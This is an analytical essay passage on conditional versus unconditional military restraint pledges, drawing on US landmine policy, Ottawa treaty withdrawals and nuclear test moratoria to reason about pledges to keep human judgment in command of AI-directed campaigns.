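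Biden made this promise four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, while Russian forces were using mines there. Any clause tied to a rival's conduct would have favored looser rules, but American policy became stricter. A later Congressional Research Service brief records that when a journalist or official at the announcement asked how the search for alternatives was going, the State Department's representative referred the question to the Pentagon. Clinton had made joining the treaty depend on that search twenty-four years earlier. The year before Biden's promise, *Members of Congress Pressure Biden to Reverse Trump Landmine Policy* (Holst, 2021) reported that a group of members had complained of more than two decades of foot-dragging by both parties.

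### What the Korea exception kept in store

The Korea exception, though it sounds narrow, gave the armed forces a reason to keep mines in storage. The United States no longer controls any minefields in Korea, and FCNL says South Korea is now responsible for the ones the United States laid. FCNL still puts the American stock at about three million anti-personnel mines. Biden's policy called for destroying any mines not needed to defend South Korea. The Congressional Research Service listed among the open questions how many mines that defence required, and when and where the Pentagon would destroy the rest.

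Mines kept for use in Korea can also be used elsewhere. In November 2024 Biden approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and according to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, he approved a second batch twelve days later. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) reports that officials wanted to counter Russia's growing reliance on infantry to attack Ukrainian positions. The administration could have justified the transfer as retaliation, since Russia had already mined Ukraine on an enormous scale, but it relied on this tactical argument instead and called the transfer a "limited exception".

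The transfer went against the promises not to export mines or help others break the treaty. Ukraine had ratified the treaty in 2005, so it could not lawfully accept the mines. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin stressed that they would destroy themselves, but the treaty also bans self-destructing mines.

A government that has made one exception seems to find the next one easier to write. In June 2026 Representative André Carson of Indiana drafted an amendment that would put limits on anti-personnel mines into law, which would be harder to undo than a presidential policy. But *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Carson, 2026) still keeps the exception for Korea, adds one for support to Ukraine, and allows stockpiles for both.

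An exception to a pledge of human command could do even more damage than one to a landmine pledge. Suppose a state pledged not to let AI direct its campaigns except in one region, where it expected to be outnumbered. It would still have to buy the software, connect it to its forces and train staff officers to work with it. Extending the software to another region might then need only new maps, new data and a change in permissions, whereas moving the mines to Ukraine took ships or aircraft and left a public record.

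### The memorandum of December 2025

On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ended Biden's restrictions. His memorandum, from what the administration now calls the Department of War (2025), says that Trump had rescinded the 2022 presidential policy. In it Hegseth orders a review, sets out what he expects it to recommend, and attaches an interim policy that took effect immediately.

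Hegseth justified the change by citing "one of the most dangerous security environments" in the country's history. He named no rival and alleged no breach. The memorandum describes the uses of mines in almost the same words as the Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020): mines protect defenders, channel an enemy into places where American fire can hit it, and reduce the number of troops needed. The 2020 policy said they were needed for long-term strategic competition. Nobody could establish the day a dangerous security environment began or that it was over, so it cannot usefully serve as a trigger, and the memorandum gives no indication of what would bring the old limits back.

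The interim policy removes geographic limits, in effect extending the Korea exception to the rest of the world. It also lets combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American forces in a region or for a particular function, authorise the use of mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". Commanders do not need permission first, but must inform the secretary as soon as practicable after authorising use. Planners are to assume that mines will be available in such cases. These provisions restore the 2020 policy.

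The 2020 policy continued the destruction of any persistent mines left in inactive stockpiles, but Hegseth's 2025 policy has the services destroy only mines that are inoperable or unsafe. Another clause limits the persistent mines kept for training to the minimum necessary, which is hard to reconcile with the narrower rule on destruction. Still, on a plain reading, the Pentagon no longer has a general duty to destroy old persistent mines that work, even though it promises never to use them. It is unclear how many are left.

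Hegseth gave the review 90 days, which ended on 2 March 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a final policy since then, and FCNL's guide, written after reports from Iran that month, still treats the December memorandum as current. The delay makes less difference because Hegseth had already listed five features he expected in the policy, including no geographic limits and authority for commanders, and the interim rules stay in force until he signs new ones. In 2020, by contrast, the department finished a study before it changed the policy.

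The government did not announce the change. The Washington Post disclosed it on 19 December, in a story that the Daily Herald also carried. Until then, outsiders could have kept relying for more than two weeks on a promise that no longer existed. An unconditional pledge is supposed to be easier to follow than a conditional one because the state must revoke it openly, but it loses that advantage if the state can revoke it in an internal memorandum.

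The first test of the new rules may have come in Iran. In March 2026 weapons experts identified American BLU-91/B mines near a village outside Shiraz, according to FCNL. These are anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover, as CBS News noted. But the Gator system that scatters them is also designed to deliver anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked in April whether American forces had used the system, where, and with which munitions. The reports do not establish that American forces used anti-personnel mines. If they did, it would be their first use of such mines since an isolated case in Afghanistan in 2002.

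### Why one restriction survived

Bush's promise to give up persistent mines has stayed in place through four changes of policy, while everything else in the table below has switched back and forth.

| Policy | Self-destructing anti-personnel mines outside Korea | Persistent mines | New production of anti-personnel mines | Joining the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, 2004 | Allowed | None after 2010 | Allowed | Rejected |
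| Obama, 2014 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | A goal with no date |
| Trump, 2020 | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed if self-destructing | Dropped |
| Biden, 2022 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | A goal with no date |
| Hegseth, 2025 | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed if self-destructing | Dropped |

International law explains part of this. The United States has accepted a 1996 protocol that requires anti-personnel mines dropped from aircraft or fired by artillery to self-destruct, and to deactivate if that fails. The American policy goes further by requiring all mines, including those that soldiers place by hand, to self-destruct within 30 days. Hegseth could have allowed some persistent mines without violating the protocol.

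The more important reason is probably that the armed forces give up very little by accepting the restriction. An army that expects to move does not want its own old minefields in the way. When the United States last used mines on a large scale, in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, it relied on types that it could scatter quickly and that were supposed to self-destruct.

The restriction on persistent mines also helps people who want to use other mines. The 2020 and 2025 policies both defend American mines on humanitarian grounds by contrasting them with persistent ones, and a defence secretary who brought persistent mines back could no longer make that argument. FCNL rejects the contrast, citing a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that "smart" mines used in the Gulf War failed 150 times as often as the Pentagon had reported. A mine that fails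 to destroy itself is a danger to anyone who finds it, even if its trigger has stopped working. The surviving promise may therefore protect civilians less than its wording suggests, which would be another reason it has been easy to keep.

The promise had no exceptions after 2010, but the ban on production suggests that this is not why it lasted. Obama's version of that ban had no condition and no exception for Korea, and Trump cancelled it after less than six years. A state can apparently keep an unconditional promise through several hostile governments if none of them wants what the promise forbids. If the pledges on nuclear launches last for the same reason, we will learn little from them about whether a pledge covering campaigns would last.

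### A treaty that does not depend on Russia

Members of the Ottawa treaty, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, pledge "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains the same words. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the annual survey by the main campaign against mines, sets out members' duties. A new member must immediately stop using, making, storing and transferring the mines, destroy its stocks within four years and clear its minefields within ten. It may keep a few mines for training people to find and remove them, but none to defend a particular border. Russia never joined, but its absence did not change Finland's or Poland's obligations under the treaty.

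A member can leave the treaty on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months run out, it remains bound until the war is over. The rule is plainly meant to stop governments from leaving when they most want mines. It also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave early, because if it waits, it could still be bound by the treaty when the invasion comes.

In March 2025 ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. The treaty then lost all five:

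| State | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Abramson reports that the five justified their decisions by Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (2025) gives their reason as growing military threats from Russia. Russia already had large stocks of mines when the five joined the treaty, but they later came to think an invasion was more likely. Neither a retaliation clause nor a parity clause quite describes this reason for leaving. Mines are useful to an outnumbered defender whether or not the attacker has any, so a Russian promise to give up mines would not have removed it. Similarly, a small army that wanted AI command software to make up for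 a shortage of trained staff officers might still want it even if a larger neighbour kept every decision with people.

The treaty still limited what these states could do after they left it, because they had spent years without the usual stocks of mines and now have to rebuild them. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines, and FCNL reports that Poland may need a million for its borders with Belarus and Russia. The United States, which never accepted the treaty's limits, needed only a signature to make its existing mines available worldwide.

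A treaty with the Geneva Protocol's old reservations might have kept all five as members. They would have been bound only towards other members, so they could have stored mines against Russia all along and laid them if it attacked. The treaty would have more members, and they would hold more mines. The number of states that stay in a treaty is therefore a poor measure of restraint unless one also considers what the treaty requires of them.

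Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw in the same way. It announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025, according to The Star, but in July it told the other members that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls the attempt unlawful, and the members rejected it at their December meeting in Geneva, which Ukraine did not attend. Their final report says that no member may suspend the treaty or its own duties under it, and asks Ukraine to keep working with the other members within the treaty.

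Ukraine was in effect claiming an unwritten condition that releases a member fighting off an invasion from the treaty until the war ends. If the other members had agreed, the treaty would have bound each member only until it had a serious use for mines. They refused, but in June 2026 Ukraine was still formally a member and still not applying the treaty (The Diplomatic Insight, 2026). The members responded more mildly to the five countries that left lawfully, expressing "regret" and calling the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

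Of the 166 states that belonged to the treaty before the withdrawals, 161 stayed. Lebanon has since joined, bringing the total to 162, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now*, a summary from the mine-clearance charity Mines Advisory Group. That count includes Ukraine, but also many states that have no hostile army on their borders and give up almost nothing by staying, so it probably makes the treaty look stronger than it is. Norway is better evidence of the treaty's strength because it borders Russia and remains a member, though its stretch of border is short and remote. Most of the members most exposed to Russia abandoned the unconditional promise, but the treaty as a whole has not collapsed.

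### Revocable policy as a simpler explanation

A sceptic could reply that the American record has little to do with conditions. On this view, the rules kept changing because presidents and defence secretaries made them alone, and their successors could undo them the same way. This fits the dates well, since Obama and Biden tightened the rules and Bush and Trump loosened them. No official ever changed the policy because they found that a condition had been met. An unconditional policy would have been just as easy to cancel, as the ban on production was.

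This seems right about the timing of the reversals, except for the transfer to Ukraine, when Biden overrode his own policy. It does not explain why the rules were still only policy. Clinton wanted a ban and was in office when the treaty opened for signature. The United States stayed out in 1997 because he needed an exception for Korea, and his condition about substitutes then delayed the decision until a president who opposed joining had taken office. If the United States had joined, a later president who wanted mines would have had to give public notice, wait six months and hope that no war began in the meantime. He would also have had to rebuild the stockpile, which would have been destroyed.

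The United States might not have joined even without the condition. Joining takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which Clinton might well have lost. The armed forces' desire to keep mines could also explain both the condition and the failure to join, in which case the condition was more a symptom than a cause. The strongest case against the condition concerns stockpiles, because the Korea exception gave the Pentagon a standing reason to keep mines that later presidents could send or use elsewhere.

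The reversals also changed American conduct less than one would expect. Between 2004 and 2014, and again from 2020 to 2022, the rules allowed American forces to use self-destructing mines anywhere. According to Abramson, they used no mines banned by the treaty in those years, and the United States produced no new ones. The stigma the treaty attached to mines may have held them back even though the United States had not joined. But they were mostly fighting insurgents, against whom mines are of limited use, so it is hard to say how much of this was restraint.

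## Nuclear test moratoria and who decides that a condition is broken

Promises to stop testing nuclear weapons have usually depended on what a rival did, unlike any of the American promises on landmines. Seismometers in other countries record underground nuclear explosions, which should make a rival's test easy to detect, but since early 2026 governments have been arguing over a tremor too faint for seismologists to explain. Governments have also refrained from testing even after a rival's test that nobody disputed.

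### The Soviet halt of 1985 to 1987

On 29 July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. His statement, which the Soviet mission sent to the United Nations in *Letter dated 30 July 1985* (Safronchuk, 1985), said the halt would last until 1 January 1986 and would continue after that "if the United States, for its part, refrains from setting off nuclear explosions". In a later paper circulated at the United Nations, the Soviet Union said that the decision depended entirely on the United States.

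The United States kept testing. A State Department spokesman said a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. The Soviet halt should have lapsed under its own terms at the start of 1986, but Gorbachev extended it three times, the last time in August 1986.

Nobody doubted that the condition had failed, since Washington was testing openly. Gorbachev evidently continued the halt to press for a mutual ban, arguing that without tests neither side could upgrade its weapons. But the unilateral halt was awkward at home. According to an American analysis in the Reagan Library, he twice used televised speeches to reassure Soviet citizens, some of whom had written letters saying they feared the halt put the country at risk.

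The Soviet Union eventually set a firmer condition. Deputy foreign minister Vladimir Petrovsky announced that it would resume testing in 1987 if the United States conducted another test, according to a catalogue entry at Digital Commonwealth, an online archive in Massachusetts. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February.

The Soviet Union had gone almost nineteen months without a test but had not obtained the mutual halt it wanted. The United States had given up nothing. Moscow probably lost little militarily, because it had hundreds of earlier tests to draw on and needed only about three weeks to resume testing. Gorbachev gained some standing for stopping first. Formal talks on limiting tests opened in November 1987, though it is hard to say how much the halt contributed to them.

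### Why China's test did not end American restraint

In 1992 Congress stopped American testing for nine months. It allowed up to 15 tests after that, to check that the weapons were safe and reliable, and banned testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. The Clinton administration planned nine of the permitted tests but dropped them after opposition in Congress, according to Down To Earth's *US abandons plans to test weapons* (1993). In *The President's Radio Address* on 3 July, Clinton (1993) extended the halt at least through September 1994, "as long as no other nation tests".

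Three months later, China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur, in its north-western desert. The White House itself announced the test, so the evidence was not in dispute. But the United States did not test in reply and has not conducted a nuclear explosion since.

This was partly because Clinton had promised only that, if another country broke the moratorium, he would tell the Department of Energy to prepare for tests and ask Congress for permission to hold them. After China's test, he ordered the preparations at once. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1993) then listed four things he would consider before deciding whether to test: how much additional tests would improve American weapons, how China and others had responded to the call for a global moratorium, how the talks on a test ban were going, and how American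 tests would affect efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons.

More importantly, Clinton did not want to test. In July he had called the American arsenal safe and reliable and concluded that the benefits of more tests were not worth encouraging other countries to resume testing. American warheads were still as reliable after China's test as before it, and testing in response would not have deprived China of what it had learned. In terms of the repeated game, the United States was close to harmony, where a state that matches its rival mainly hurts itself.

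The threat also failed to stop China, which kept testing until 1996. Chinese leaders may have guessed that Clinton would not carry it out, or may have wanted the tests enough not to care.

The condition that Congress wrote into the U.S. Code has also been met. India tested on 11 May 1998, and Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000) records that Clinton responded with sanctions under a different law, imposing them on India within two days and on Pakistan by the end of the month. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

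On a plain reading, the statutory ban ended in 1998, but every president since then has kept the moratorium. The United States has signed but not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions. The treaty has not entered into force, but testing has become rare. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), the head of the treaty's organisation counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the fifty years before it opened for signature, and fewer than a dozen announced weapon tests in the thirty years since.

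### The accusation against China

On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. This sounds like a parity clause, but he did not identify what the other countries were doing or what the United States would do to match them. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads and already does so in many ways. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, and others missile flights. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question.

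In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020 and of having prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes of TNT. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the treaty. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026), DiNanno raised the allegation while discussing what Trump had meant by "equal basis".

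DiNanno said that China had hidden the explosion by "decoupling", which means setting off a device inside a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. A 2012 report by the American National Academies of Sciences, which Liang cites, found that decoupling in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 300-tonne test would then look like one of about 8 to 15 tonnes. The treaty's monitoring network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes and above. Seismologists can detect much smaller ones at known test sites, where they have recordings of past explosions for comparison, but identifying the cause of a signal is harder than detecting it.

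The public evidence is inconclusive. The treaty organisation detected two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart that day, but Floyd said the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal from the region at the time the United States had given. The signal's compressional waves were strong relative to its shear waves, as can happen in an explosion. But earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. A CSIS study of satellite images was also inconclusive, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*. PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute, noted in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) that no other government had confirmed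 the claim as of 17 February.

China called the accusation groundless and said that the United States was inventing a pretext for its own tests. In an interview published by China's Foreign Ministry (2026), a Chinese ambassador cited an earlier statement by Floyd that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. But the network might well have failed to identify so small a test, which weakens this defence. The United States may have secret intelligence that makes its case much stronger, but the date, time and magnitude it has given are not enough to tell a bomb from an earthquake.

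American officials still treat the matter as settled. On 30 September 2026, NNSA, the agency that looks after American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve the detection of decoupled tests. The agency said the United States had "determined" that the 2020 event was a Chinese test, and referred readers to a State Department statement from February (NNSA 2026).

By early December 2026 neither country had announced a nuclear explosion. Russia's restraint is conditional. Vladimir Putin said in November 2025 that Russia would respond if the United States or another party to the treaty tested, according to Taisiya Zakharova's report for Vesti, *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). If the United States resumed testing because of a mistaken finding about China, it could therefore give Russia a genuine reason to follow. Specialists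 in *Experts* (Losey 2025) predicted that other countries would follow American tests with their own to catch up in nuclear knowledge, much the same worry Clinton had in 1993.

Governments have shown some interest in better evidence. In October 2026 CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported talks about such visits, an idea China had raised, and Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026) added that the United States was willing to discuss visits to test sites. In November about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised inspections at an exercise in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). The treaty does not allow real inspections until it enters into force.

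### A condition gives a government a choice

Gorbachev and Clinton both continued their nuclear test moratoria after the conditions for them had failed. Russia, by contrast, ended its moratorium on intermediate-range missiles in August 2025 partly because it expected American deployments that had not yet happened. Each government's aims at the time seem to explain these decisions better than the wording of its condition does.

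This discretion can be useful, because an automatic clause would have required the United States to answer China in 1993 with tests that its president thought would do more harm than good. But discretion also makes the pledge less informative to a rival, which cannot be sure that the other state will match its restraint or respond if it breaks the condition. The rival still has to work out what the other government wants, much as it would without the condition.

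A condition also gives a convenient reason to a government that wants to abandon restraint. The government can say that its rival broke the bargain instead of having to argue that the promise was a mistake. Ambiguous evidence is especially useful for this because nobody can disprove the accusation.

It is hard to tell whether the United States has used the Chinese allegation in this way. Trump gave his instruction more than three months before DiNanno made the accusation public, which could mean that officials looked for a justification afterward. But the State Department had already expressed concern about Chinese testing in 2019, so Trump may have been acting on intelligence that the government had held for years. In either case, American law did not require a new Chinese test before the United States could resume testing, so the allegation matters mainly as a public argument for resuming.

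### Setting a standard of proof in advance

A government could make its condition harder to abuse by announcing what evidence would satisfy it. It might promise to resume nuclear tests only if the international network identified an explosion of at least 500 tonnes, or if two independent seismic networks and another kind of evidence, such as radioactive gas, indicated a smaller one. It could also promise to publish the data and wait 90 days before acting. The public evidence on the 2020 event would not meet this standard.

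The drawback is that a rival could conduct small tests without releasing the other state from its pledge. How much this matters depends on what the rival could learn from them. According to the National Academies report, tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety and with simple low-yield designs, while tests between 100 and 1,000 tonnes could help a country improve its implosion weapons. A 500-tonne threshold would therefore allow some useful cheating. The United States could probably tolerate more of this than most countries, because it has the results of about a thousand tests, but it would still be taking a real risk.

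A government could ignore its own standard, but it would have to do so openly, and other people could compare its claims with the evidence. Seismology makes that comparison possible. NORSAR published its assessment less than two weeks after DiNanno's speech, using data that the United States did not control. Without such data, the public would have had only an American accusation and a Chinese denial.

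### Two honest readings of one fast response

No instrument can detect human judgment in military command the way seismometers detect nuclear tests, because a missile launch looks the same whether or not the commander seriously considered refusing. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a group of experts on their use of AI in nuclear command, but that would not cover conventional campaigns.

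Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, have each promised to keep human judgment in command for as long as the other does. During a border crisis, one of A's missiles sinks one of B's patrol boats. Four minutes later, B's forces strike eleven radar sites, jam A's communications and begin moving two brigades. A knows that B has bought campaign-planning software, and A's analysts conclude that no human staff could have planned this response in four minutes, so an AI system must have directed it.

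B's government sincerely denies this. The general in charge had spent the previous week working on the plan with help from the software, and had rejected two earlier versions. When the boat sank, the only decision left was whether to carry out the plan. B considers this human judgment because the general understood the plan and could have refused. A could reasonably reply that four minutes was not long enough to check whether the plan still suited the situation.

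The two governments could disagree even if they interpreted the speed of the response the same way. Suppose both think a command run by AI would react this fast 90 percent of the time, and a well-prepared human staff 30 percent of the time. The fast response is then three times as likely if B has delegated. Before the crisis, A put the chance that B had delegated at 50 percent. B's government, which knows its general but cannot be certain how its officers use the software, put it at 10 percent. The table shows how each should revise its estimate.

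| | Chance of delegation before the response | Odds before | Odds after | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's government | 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| B's government | 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

Both governments have reasoned correctly from the same event, but A now thinks B has probably broken its promise and B thinks it probably has not. If A's pledge allows it to delegate once a breach is "more likely than not", A can do so in good faith, so a false alarm can end a pledge that neither side meant to break. B will see that A ignored an honest denial, and may conclude that A wanted an excuse.

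B could try to reassure A by releasing records. A log showing that the general approved the plan would help little, because it would look the same if the general had approved the plan without thinking. The two rejected versions would be better evidence. If such records were four times as likely to exist where the general was exercising judgment, A's estimate would fall from 75 percent to about 43 percent. But releasing the records would also reveal B's war plans, and A might suspect that B had forged the records. An outside body might be able to examine them in confidence.

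A could instead announce in advance that speed alone would never count as proof of delegation. It might require an order transferring authority to the software, or testimony from officers who had seen the software direct a campaign, and let B respond before A acted. This standard would have prevented the mistake in the example, but it would also miss most delegation that happened through routine approval. A would rarely be released from its pledge, so the pledge would be nearly unconditional in practice. With a much looser standard, A could release itself whenever B's commanders were well prepared.

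## Whether unconditional restraint is exploited or copied

An unconditional pledge would avoid these disputes about evidence, because the state would keep its commanders in charge whatever it concluded about its rival. Critics expect the rival to exploit this, while supporters expect other states to copy it. Governments have made enough unilateral promises about nuclear weapons and satellites to partly test both predictions, though none covers the command of military campaigns.

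### Why a rival might take advantage

The exploitation argument needs four premises:

1. A rival would gain by delegating command to AI while the pledging state held back.
2. The rival's choice depends on the pledge, so it would be less likely to delegate if it expected the other state to do the same.
3. The pledging state could not catch up before the rival's advantage had done its damage.
4. That damage would outweigh anything the pledge achieved by encouraging restraint elsewhere.

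The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and defence, made a large part of this argument in 2021. A chapter of its final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, partly because commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". The chapter argued that nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the code inside other countries' weapons, and that the treaty would mainly put pressure on states that obey international law. A unilateral pledge looks even easier to exploit, since the rival would not have promised anything.

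The commission noted that neither Russia nor China had published anything like Directive 3000.09, and that Russia had sent poorly performing ground robots to fight in Syria. A Chinese manufacturer was also advertising an armed drone, the Blowfish A3, as able to carry out lethal strikes autonomously. This is fair evidence that both countries would accept risks that the Pentagon says it avoids. It is weaker evidence that they would break a promise, because none of this broke a commitment.

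The robots in Syria are also a reason to doubt that a rival would gain at all, because an army that fields a machine before it works takes a risk for little return. A gain is more plausible in campaign planning, and China's armed forces clearly expect some benefit from AI. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a study in which Georgetown University researchers examined thousands of Chinese military procurement requests since 2022. They include requests for prototypes to pilot unmanned vehicles, detect cyberattacks, and find and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. But procurement requests show only what an army hopes for, and delegation could still harm whichever state does it.

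The same study gives a reason to doubt that China's choice depends on anyone else's pledge. The researchers suggest that China's leaders want these systems partly because they distrust their own officers. More than half of the top officers have lost their posts since Xi Jinping began a crackdown on corruption in 2022. Leaders who want the systems for that reason will want them whether or not American generals stay in charge.

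If that is right, an American pledge would not cause China to delegate, but it could still leave American commanders slower in a war. Critics of unconditional pledges often treat these two complaints as one. A pledge might tempt a rival to do something it would not otherwise have done, or it might constrain a state facing a rival that was going to delegate anyway. A pledge can tempt a rival only if the rival believes it, but the rival can benefit from a slower opponent whether or not it believes the pledge.

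The hardest case for defenders of unconditional restraint is biological weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, and the Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme in breach of the 1972 treaty banning them. The renunciation probably did not cause the expansion, since the Soviet programme was already decades old and some of its scientists later said they had believed the Americans were cheating too. People who disbelieve a pledge are not deciding to exploit it, but the Soviet Union still had weapons that the United States had destroyed.

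How quickly a state could catch up with a rival depends on what its pledge forbids. A pledge to keep human judgment in command can allow planning software to advise but not to decide. An army that already used such software for advice could very quickly authorise it to decide, so most of the delay would come from not noticing that the rival had done so. The commission also held that once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, machines can complete the later steps without reducing human accountability. If a pledge allowed this, a rival that let machines make the decision too would save only the time that people take to decide. That saving might matter little over a long war but could matter a great deal in the first days of one, when the exploitation argument is strongest.

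Nobody can measure the last premise well, and the commission reached different conclusions about it for different weapons. In the same chapter, it urged the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to issue similar statements. It accepted that nobody could verify such statements, but thought an American one could reduce fears of a surprise attack run by AI and might encourage other countries to make equivalent pledges.

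The commission called this nuclear problem "a classic prisoner's dilemma", but its reasoning fits the stag hunt better. It argued that countries would have less incentive to build risky command systems if they were confident that others were not building them. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would still be tempted to cheat. The commission seems to have accepted an unverifiable promise where it thought fear was the main reason to delegate, and rejected one where it thought rivals wanted an advantage. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which category campaign command belongs in.

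### Whether rivals believe the promise

The best evidence on whether rivals believe unconditional pledges comes from promises not to use nuclear weapons first. Realist scholars, who emphasise material power, tend to regard these promises as "cheap talk", according to *It's Time for a U.S. No-First-Use Nuclear Policy*. A state that has made such a promise could still launch first, and nobody could stop it.

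In *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Talmadge, Michelini and Narang (2024) studied how adversaries perceived the no-first-use pledges of the Soviet Union, China and India. They drew on the logic of costly signals, which holds that a statement reveals little about a government's intentions if an insincere government could make it just as easily. They therefore expected an adversary to judge the risk of a first strike from political relations and the other side's forces, whether or not that side had made a pledge, and tested this against the available evidence of what adversaries thought. An abstract of their draft, on a University of Oslo page, lists the periods studied as 1977 to 1991 for the Soviet Union, 1964 onwards for China and 1999 onwards for India.

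Adversaries found a pledge credible only if relations were already fairly benign or the pledging state's armed forces could not use nuclear weapons first against them. These conditions were rare. Usually relations were hostile and the pledging state had at least a latent ability to strike first, so the adversary assumed it might. The draft adds that when an adversary did believe a pledge, the pledge was "almost by definition unnecessary". A state that was friendly or could not strike first already posed little threat.

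Disbelief in Brezhnev's pledge seems to have been justified. Gural reports in *Declaratory Policy and Nuclear Competition* that, according to East German military archives, Soviet forces kept rehearsing a pre-emptive nuclear strike on NATO, even for a war in which NATO had used only conventional weapons. The defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, led the resistance to changing the doctrine. American analysts had not believed the pledge, since CIA analysts expected in a 1983 memorandum that Soviet war plans would include an attempt to strike before NATO could use its own nuclear weapons. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993.

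China did more to support its promise. For decades it stored its warheads at central sites, away from the missiles, which made its forces slower to use and easier to destroy. Mount (2024), in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks*, calls this a costly signal of commitment. It did not persuade Admiral Charles Richard, then the commander of American nuclear forces, who told Congress in 2020, "I could drive a truck through that no first use policy". Central storage slows a first strike but does not prevent one, so under the theory of costly signals it would only partly reassure a hostile state. China has since expanded its arsenal quickly and, according to the Pentagon, keeps some of its forces at higher readiness, which gives American officials more reason for doubt.

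Pakistani officials say they never believed India's pledge either, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019).

These are only three countries' pledges, and public statements are an imperfect guide to belief. A Pakistani general who admitted to trusting India's promise, for example, would weaken the case for Pakistan's own arsenal. Some evidence also suggests that a pledge can do good without winning much trust. Asialink's *Crisis, stability and confidence building measures in China–India–Pakistan nuclear triangle* notes that China and India avoided nuclear rhetoric after their soldiers clashed in June 2020, and attributes this at least partly to their no-first-use pledges. But the soldiers had fought hand to hand on a remote border, so neither government had much reason to mention nuclear weapons.

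AI pledges would probably meet even more disbelief. The states that worry most about each other's military AI are not on good terms, and any army with campaign-planning software could let the software decide.

### What disbelief does to both arguments

Disbelief weakens the case that a pledge reassures rivals, but it weakens the exploitation argument by the same amount. Let q be the probability, in the rival's view, that the pledging state will really hold back. Let h be the rival's chance of delegating if it is sure of that restraint, and g its chance of delegating if it is sure there will be none. Its overall chance of delegating is

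qh + (1 − q)g.

If a pledge raises q by Δ, the rival's chance of delegating changes by Δ(h − g). An opportunist has an h larger than g, so the pledge makes it more likely to delegate. A rival that delegates out of fear has an h smaller than g, so the pledge makes it less likely to delegate. In both cases the effect can be no larger than Δ, the change in belief. The table uses invented figures.

| Type of rival | Chance of delegating if sure of restraint (h) | Chance if sure of none (g) | Effect if belief rises 5 points | Effect if belief rises 50 points |
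|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | 70% | 50% | Up 1 point | Up 10 points |
| Fearful | 30% | 50% | Down 1 point | Down 10 points |

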